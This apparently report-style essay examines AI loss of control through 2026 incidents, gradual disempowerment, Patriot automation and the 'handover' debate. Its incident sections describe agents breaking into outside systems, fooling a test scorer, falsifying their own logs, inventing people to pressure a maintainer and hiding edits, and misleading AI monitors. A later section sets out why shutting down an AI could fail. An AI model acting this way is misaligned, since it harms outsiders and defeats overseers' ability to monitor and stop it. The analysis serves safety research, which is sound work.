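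Ying and colleagues wrote the faulty summaries themselves and made sure that a forbidden tool was available at the worst moment, so the 62% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in use. They also tested no models from Anthropic or Google. Wang and colleagues' results show that summaries do lose instructions without anyone arranging it. Their agent deleted emails in 30% of sessions, but that test was also built to reveal the problem.

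Their threshold for loss of control is also low. Moving a meeting without permission counts, even if the organiser could move it back a minute later. Most of these actions would be deviations on the scale that runs from deviation to strict loss of control. None of the experiments tested whether people could have noticed the action, reversed it or stopped the agent, and an agent's action could count even if the agent resisted no one.

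The builder can also apply the simplest remedies. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that stores the user's limits separately and adds them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Removing the unsafe tool is even more reliable because it works whether or not the agent remembers the rule. But this is possible only when the job can be done without the tool. An agent that restores a company's servers overnight, for example, needs a tool that can change them.

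## What happened when agents exceeded their limits in 2026

In the experiments on overstepping, researchers deliberately removed the instruction or supplied the forbidden tool. During 2026 similar conditions arose by accident, and agents broke into the systems of outside organisations or tried to deceive people who had no part in their work. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests, which measure what a criminal could do with a model. Testers give an agent a practice target to break into, and the agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop public versions of the model from helping with hacking, so that the test measures the model's abilities and not the filters.

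### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It deliberately left out the safeguards it uses for its public products, and it gave some agents enough computing power to run for days. It did not give them internet access and intended each one to work alone, but they could all install software through a shared internal service.

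Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw the agent had to exploit could not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. The shared service also had security flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and it let agents see traces of one another's work.

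The trouble began in May, during training, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the shared service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month agents had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI thinks the habit developed from training in which it had let agents work in teams. If so, the company built in cooperation for some tasks, and the agents carried it over to others they were supposed to do alone.

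Staff missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one team saw an agent using the messages and other agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July.

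Agents had a new message board by the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened on it after spending six days at OpenAI going through the records. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files posted in under a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result.

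Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held these flags back because they had read in ExploitGym's published paper that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Most of their joint work therefore went into fooling the scoring program, and their search for information about the program led to the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in the company's software to run programs on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents did so even though they recognised the attack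 as unethical and outside their task. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. A few agents refused and left, and some tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the attack lost much of its force. Nobody has explained why they stopped, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. Meanwhile, agents turned to OpenAI's own research computers and gained full control of one cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the cause. OpenAI stopped the tests,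 locked away the research model that had driven most of the activity, and made the incident public on 21 July.

The agents' motive is in dispute. Early coverage, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but it agrees with Wijk and colleagues that most of the agents already had the correct flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check these agents were trying to get around, so they could have passed by submitting the flag days earlier. Omohundro's ideal agent breaks rules when that serves its goal, but these agents broke into another company unnecessarily because they misunderstood how their work would be scored.

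Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation's weaknesses in detail. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had made their own logs show something other than what they had done, apparently as small trials. OpenAI could also redact what it considered confidential, and the investigators did not examine the training, the safeguards or the attack on OpenAI's own computers.

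OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI has since tested the current version and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in late July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. The testers did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction.

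In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. The error is only a partial explanation, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same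 challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI's staff didn't notice the activity until 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They then ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

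The main dispute is about what Mythos 5 took its targets to be. It had referred to them as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was a reasonable mistake, the incident would reveal more about a confusing test than about the model. AISI's own researchers tested this possibility in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took the summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue on a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the same situation.

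With about four additions describing the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. The Tencent team found broadly the same effect when it restored missing limits, except that in AISI's test the restored limit sometimes failed.

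Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model.

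To find out whether other models would do the same, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the agent could go after an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in other runs for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
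| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it could not see how to, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might well have done so. Anthropic's later models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have behaved better with real people at the other end, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

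### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic had also switched off its filters, but the internet access its models used to break into real systems was a mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

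Anthropic has since published a closer study. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic reports that before Mythos 5 published its malicious software package, it had looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. OpenAI likewise lists the lack of a safe way to give up as one of the causes of its own incident.

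Nobody stopped any of these runs at the time. Two of the three organisations in the first report did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. After the fourth incident turned up in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

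That is good evidence that break-ins on this scale were rare at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about subtler cases, because an AI reviewer can be misled. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

Commentators and Anthropic disagree about whether the models were simply misled. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that the test environment accidentally gave the model false information, which it believed. The evidence partly supports this for Opus 4.7, which had assumed that its real target was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic reran the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

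The explanation doesn't fit Mythos 5 well. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same results one at a time, without the rest of the job, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily when it had stronger evidence that the internet was real, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Even the internal model that had stopped when it recognised a real target carried on in most reruns.

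Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked an outsider in 1% of runs or fewer. A gap this large between simulations of the same kind of incident suggests that the rates depend heavily on details of the test, so we can't use either set to estimate how often such attacks would happen in actual use.

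### A place in a gym class

The clearest case outside a laboratory is much smaller. An Australian man, whom the press calls Andrew, found booking his gym classes a chore and gave the job to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. He let it use his gym account but did not ask it to look for security flaws.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's booking software never checked whether the person cancelling a booking was the person who had made it. The agent first found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which it described as a test, and reported that Andrew had moved up to third, in a message quoted in *AI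 Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026).

The agent itself told Andrew what it had done. The harm was one lost place in a queue, which the agent could not restore. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), responded with advice to give agents only low-risk tasks and have a person approve what they do. It called the behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

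This case is less well sourced than the laboratory cases. The accounts all rely on Andrew's interview with ABC News, and they differ on whether the agent booked weeks or months ahead. Some readers of Schneier's blog doubted the whole story. Andrew's role is also debatable. He asked only whether he could move up the waiting list, but that could happen only if someone ahead of him dropped out. His request was a mild version of an impossible task, since the agent had no proper way to carry it out.

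### The argument over "rogue"

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thinks the incidents have become too common to dismiss. He told Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, that people at first suspected the Hugging Face incident was a marketing gimmick, but similar behaviour then appeared in other tests, including AISI's. He compares agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

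The suspicion of marketing had some basis. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that such companies have always had an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. A marketing motive may well explain the tone of OpenAI's announcement, but not the break-in, which Hugging Face had reported before anyone connected it to OpenAI. It also does not apply to AISI, which has no model to sell.

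Schneier's further remark that it is "happening everywhere" goes beyond the evidence. Many of the disclosures came within weeks of each other because companies were searching old records after OpenAI's announcement, and some of the incidents they found had happened months earlier. Incidents at three developers also stem from one testing firm's error. Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test run by Irregular, the firm behind Anthropic's misconfigured exercises. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models. Even so, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all attacked real targets in 2026, and AISI's case had nothing to do with Irregular's error.

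Commentators also disagree about what to call these events. Obsolete's headline refers to "rogue hacker AIs". Thickstun accepts that the agents pursued their objectives in ways their operators did not intend, but he warns against treating every such incident as rogue AI, a phrase that suggests a science-fiction machine outgrowing all control. The writer Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. He still criticises OpenAI for failing to disclose another case sooner, in which its agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator.

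There is a good argument for dropping the word, because it suggests that the machine acquired a will of its own, which draws attention away from whoever left the connection open or let the run continue after an alert. It also misdescribes the agents' goals in most of the cases. Anthropic's models kept to their assigned exercise, as far as the company could tell, and AISI says its agents acted to complete their task and did not try to break out of their test environment.

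The opposite description, that the software only did what its setup allowed, is also misleading, because a setup can make an action possible without anybody permitting it. AISI's agents used a connection that people had given them, but OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to stop them, after noting in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Some of OpenAI's agents also stopped working on their assigned tasks and collected access and information for the group, which nobody had assigned them to do. This is the best evidence so far that agents can develop such an aim in practice, though these agents had learned teamwork in training and were all trying to pass the same kind of test.

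"Unsanctioned action" describes all four cases without assuming anything about the models' goals. Whether they also count as loss of control depends on the definition. The OpenAI case meets the UN panel's definition, because the company could not reliably constrain its agents for several days. None of the four meets the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control without extreme cost. The failure at AISI was that nobody looked for three days; once people did, they regained control within an hour.

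### How far hacking tests can be trusted as evidence

Three of the four cases come from exercises in which people told a model to break into computers, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary use. An agent in a hacking test is already attacking servers and can exceed its limits by picking the wrong one, whereas an agent doing accounts would have to start a different kind of activity. The exercise may also include simulated companies and people, which gives the model some reason to doubt that a target is real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and UK AISI reports no clear sign of it outside testing.

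The missing safeguards also make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for customers but less so for the companies' own research, where OpenAI trained and tested its agents without those protections.

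Some of the causes also occur outside hacking. Ordinary work includes impossible tasks, passwords that give broad access, and missing instructions, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine maintenance. Models can also mistake what is real outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from real work inside the company. They therefore advise testers to count harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.

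## How control can pass to AI with no rule broken

People could also lose control of AI while every system stays within its limits. They would keep the right to decide but gradually stop using it in any meaningful way. In 2016 Sotala listed this as a third way for an AI to come to act autonomously, besides escape and deliberate release. The AI stays confined and only gives advice, but people lack the time, knowledge or confidence to reject that advice.

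Sotala expects this to develop slowly. After an AI has given good advice for a while, following it becomes normal practice, and anyone who wants to overrule it has to explain why they know better. Following the advice also protects people's careers, because an official can blame the AI if its advice turns out to be bad but has no such excuse after wrongly overruling it. Sotala cites a remark by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that bureaucrats often keep to procedure so that nobody can blame them for mistakes.

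Sotala's military example is a robot that locates hidden snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers fire where it points without checking the target themselves, giving the robot its own gun would only remove a formality. A soldier who still checks might see that the robot has pointed at a child, and not fire.

### From approval to dependence

A company could hand control of its payments to an AI agent in a few sensible steps. Suppose the agent prepares 40 payments a day and a bookkeeper spends two hours checking and approving them, at three minutes each. When the business grows to 400 payments a day, checking them all would take 20 hours. The company changes the rule so that the agent pays each bill after an hour unless the bookkeeper objects. The bookkeeper can still stop a payment, but payments that nobody has checked now go out instead of waiting.

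Using the veto properly would still take 20 hours a day, so the bookkeeper checks a sample of eight payments a day. If one payment in 200 is wrong, there will be 40 wrong payments in a month of 20 working days. On average, the bookkeeper will find fewer than one of them, and has about a 45% chance of finding none. A month without finding an error looks like evidence that the agent is reliable, so the managers may decide to check even less.

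Eventually the company depends on the agent. The bookkeeper has left, only the agent's files hold the details of newer suppliers, and other departments have planned their work around immediate payment. The managers can still switch the agent off, but then the bills go unpaid.

Each of these steps may have been a good decision. If a wrong payment costs £50 on average, two a day cost £100, which is much less than the wages of the extra staff needed to check everything. But the £50 average is based on mistakes that people found in the past. If the agent starts making more expensive mistakes, the company has fewer ways to notice.

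### Seconds to say no

In missile defence, the need for speed led people to go from approving each action to holding a veto. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of experience with such systems as an Army psychologist. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

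The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to stop ballistic missiles, and approving each step by hand took too long. Hawley says the Army came out of that war trusting automatic mode far too much. In 1992 he urged its developers to be cautious, without success.

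During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, in 11 engagements, or 18% of the total. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* helps explain this high share. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. That is about one mistake per 20,000 flights, although many of those flights probably never came near a Patriot battery. A system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong about nearly one in five of the targets it fires at. Operators who have watched it ignore thousands of friendly aircraft have good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it is about to fire.

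After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to get some control back. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check before it fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready and destroyed the F-18.

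An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Patriot did make technical errors, but the Army had deliberately chosen automatic mode, and people had a veto throughout.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even if a human supervises it, when the supervision is too limited to have much effect. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the organisation reports that a January 2026 US Defense Department memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Patriot missile system's record suggests that even a rule like this achieves little if operators have a switch but not enough time or information to use it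 well.

### Whether people keep checking

The general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The same problem arises in offices. In an Anthropic experiment, testers became much less likely to catch planted dangerous commands as they received more permission requests. The experiment measured whether people would refuse an action, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would reject advice. Rejecting advice may well be harder, because a person often has to find a better answer as well as spot a bad one.

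People who stop approving every action don't necessarily stop paying attention. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. Hawley also blames the Army for much of what went wrong with Patriot, because it trusted the system naively, prepared its crews badly, and failed to recognise that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. The designers had also given crews few points at which to influence an engagement in automatic mode. Organisations can correct all of these faults, but better training will not give crews more time to act. Some Iraqi missiles in 2003 flew so briefly that crews had to detect and engage them within about 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association.

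### The argument from inferiority

The research group AI Impacts sets out a more general version of this worry in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence or long-term future. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give AI most decisions in which competence matters.
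3. AI systems will often also be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

Step 1 is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because AI Impacts counts being cheaper or faster as kinds of superiority, along with thinking better. An AI with slightly worse judgment than a manager could still get the work if it cost a hundredth as much. The models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 fell short of its standard for employees, but a company with lower standards might still use them.

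Step 2 follows only if competence outweighs everything else. People also care who is accountable for a decision and whether they had a say in it. A defendant might reasonably prefer a human judge to a more accurate machine. Competition makes it expensive for a business to act on such preferences, but courts and parliaments face less competition.

Control can pass to AI with no rule broken even without step 3, because that step describes an AI that works against people. Step 5 is also separate, because people could lose control and still be well off. In *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, AI Impacts accepts that losing control is not necessarily bad but calls it a very bad sign on the face of it.

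Step 4 is the weakest. AI Impacts itself raises the main objection, which is that people do not usually lose power by owning software far better than they are, even if it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver whose satellite navigation system chooses every turn still decides where to go. AI Impacts concludes that the argument is suggestive but not valid as it stands.

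The objection works well for navigation because the driver can tell whether the car has arrived, but it works less well when the owner cannot judge the result. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can dismiss the manager at any time. But a dishonest manager could do as well in the interview as an honest one, and the child cannot read the accounts to tell them apart.

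Adults already rely on surgeons and pension funds whose decisions they cannot fully judge, and they do not usually lose control of their lives. They can ask another expert, sue, or rely on a regulator who understands the subject. AI could also provide second opinions, and more cheaply. These would help most if the second system made different mistakes from the first, but two systems with similar training could easily make the same ones.

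Such protections also depend on people having some power outside the arrangement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could erode human influence over economies, culture and states without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought, it could weaken controls such as voting and consumer choice. A government that needs workers has a practical reason to listen when they strike. If machines did the work, the workers could still strike, but the government would have less reason to listen. Owning good software has been safe so far, but institutions have still needed people, so past experience may be a poor guide to a future in which they don't.

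Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people who believe in this kind of displacement have overestimated its speed. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that if they had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, they would probably have expected far more unemployment and disempowerment by now. This is a guess about other people's predictions, but it does suggest that how fast people hand over their work depends on more than AI's capability. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, especially if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

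### The dispute of November 2026

Ball describes a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. He says many who expect this do not think it would be good. The writer Ruxandra Teslo reports a similar attitude in *Handing over humanity* (2026). An unnamed employee of a large AI company told her that he expected AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he feared extinction more.

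The dispute became public later that month. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold this view.

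Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said people would want to hand AI the decisions that lives and safety depend on. But Amodei also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in November that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, published by Newsweek, that Amodei said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He rejects AI government, as he rejects autocracy, because efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He has mixed views on automating tasks such as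 driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Altman too called a gradual handover a terrible idea, so their public positions are close. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable and thinks Amodei's reply matches his past public statements. People already let AI make some decisions whenever they run a coding agent. But Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a better plan for superintelligence than some form of handover, and that the only real alternative is not to build it.

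Amodei's distinction is useful, but it does not rule out the slow route Sotala described. Suppose a minister uses AI to summarise replies to a public consultation, forecast the cost of three policies and draft a bill. Each of these is a task, and parliament still votes. But if nobody involved can check the forecasts, the AI may have more influence over the law than anyone who votes on it.

Amodei recognises a version of this problem in AI development. In the full post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says that using AI too autonomously to build its successors could make AI improve faster than people can control. He describes building software as a task, but still thinks it may need limits. He also urges caution about using AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work.

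### When delegation becomes loss of control

People often exercise control by delegating. Passengers in a reliable self-driving taxi give up the steering but still get where they want to go. Chin and colleagues define control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a passenger who drives badly may even gain control by taking the taxi. A machine can therefore make most of the decisions on a trip without the passenger losing control.

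Being able to take the decisions back matters more, and a formal right to do so may not be enough. Patriot crews could return to semi-automatic mode, but doing so could let a ballistic missile land. A company can dismiss its accounts agent, but if its rivals keep theirs, it may be too slow to compete. In that case, each company is free to stop using its agent, but few would accept the disadvantage of stopping alone.

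Dependence on AI is more serious when people also rely on the AI to tell them whether it is working well. Without that distinction, this standard could seem too broad, since no modern city could do without electricity for long, and hardly anyone would say that its people have lost control to the power grid. They know when the lights are off, and engineers can repair or replace one part of the grid at a time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Most people do not understand all of these now, but some do, and others can question them.

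It also matters who made the choice. A company's managers may freely decide to rely on an agent, but its suppliers and the employees who later have to work with it had no part in that decision. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this objection on a larger scale, arguing that a truly democratic process would start with whether to build such AI at all. People who never agreed to a handover may have no practical way to reverse it, even if those who arranged it still do.

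A company that uses an AI agent to pay its bills can test how easily it could take the work back by switching the agent off for a week and having staff pay the bills by hand. If the staff can do it, even if slowly, the company has delegated the work and kept control of it. If they can't tell which bills are genuine, the company has lost control of its payments, even though the agent has followed every instruction.

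## Whether a failure could be stopped, and how likely the whole route is

An agent that oversteps its limits has not yet escaped control. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the agents' activity ended when people shut it down or when the runs finished. For the loss to last, three more things would have to hold:

1. Nobody notices what the agent is doing, or people notice but cannot shut it down.
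2. The agent keeps its access to computing power, and to money if it has to pay for that power.
3. The people and systems defending against it fail.

For a loss of control to last, something also has to keep the agent going after its task ends. A system that stops when its task ends can still do a lot of damage before then.

### Noticing in time

Agents cannot easily hide a large operation, because it leaves records on computers and network connections that belong to somebody. Companies also run software that checks what agents do and what they write in their reasoning.

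These advantages did little good in the middle of 2026. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that detection took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months. Some of the delay was avoidable because OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not run on the tests in question. The amount of agent activity will be harder to deal with. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing in September that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

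That works only if the monitoring system is honest and hard to fool. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack used one of the models involved, and they admitted that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects future investigators to have one. Hobbhahn (2026) warns in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. One cause is that models can now recognise many tests and adjust their behaviour, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

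### Reaching the off switch

Every AI model runs on chips that somebody can disconnect, and a company will sometimes disconnect its own best models. After an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. This was the company's second pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The first lasted two weeks.

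The September incident also exposed a problem with the switch. The agent was working on a search task and should have been offline, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically as it should have, and that this left staff confused about whether to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

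OpenAI had still improved since July, when its agents were active for more than a week before it understood what they were doing. This time a reviewer knew about the problem during the run. The delay of two and a half hours did no reported harm, but that is a long time for software that can act in seconds. OpenAI had also announced new safeguards only a month earlier. It had considered the training safe partly because it believed the model could not reach the internet.

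In these cases one company controlled every machine it had to switch off. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, drawing on an overview by Oliver Sourbut, gives several reasons why unplugging might fail in a worse case. An AI's power could grow too fast for people to react, or too subtly for them to notice. The AI could copy itself, so that no single switch reached every copy. It could release something that spreads by itself, such as a computer virus. And people who depend on its services might resist turning it off.

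Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects political obstacles as well. In lectures in Toronto in November, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If the government then took drastic action to shut it down, an ordinary citizen might not be able to tell whether the problem was a dangerous AI or a government or company misusing AI.

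Splitting a country during an emergency would take far more skill than anything AI did in 2026. In the British test, an agent invented several people to win one software maintainer's approval for malicious code, and somebody else spotted the malware. Christiano's other obstacle requires no skill from the AI. The United States might decide that further development was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology, and it would then have to carry on or stop while its rival continued. Christiano thinks this is one of the most likely ways to end up in an extremely bad situation, and that the world's ability to slow AI down may already be inadequate.

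### Computing power and money

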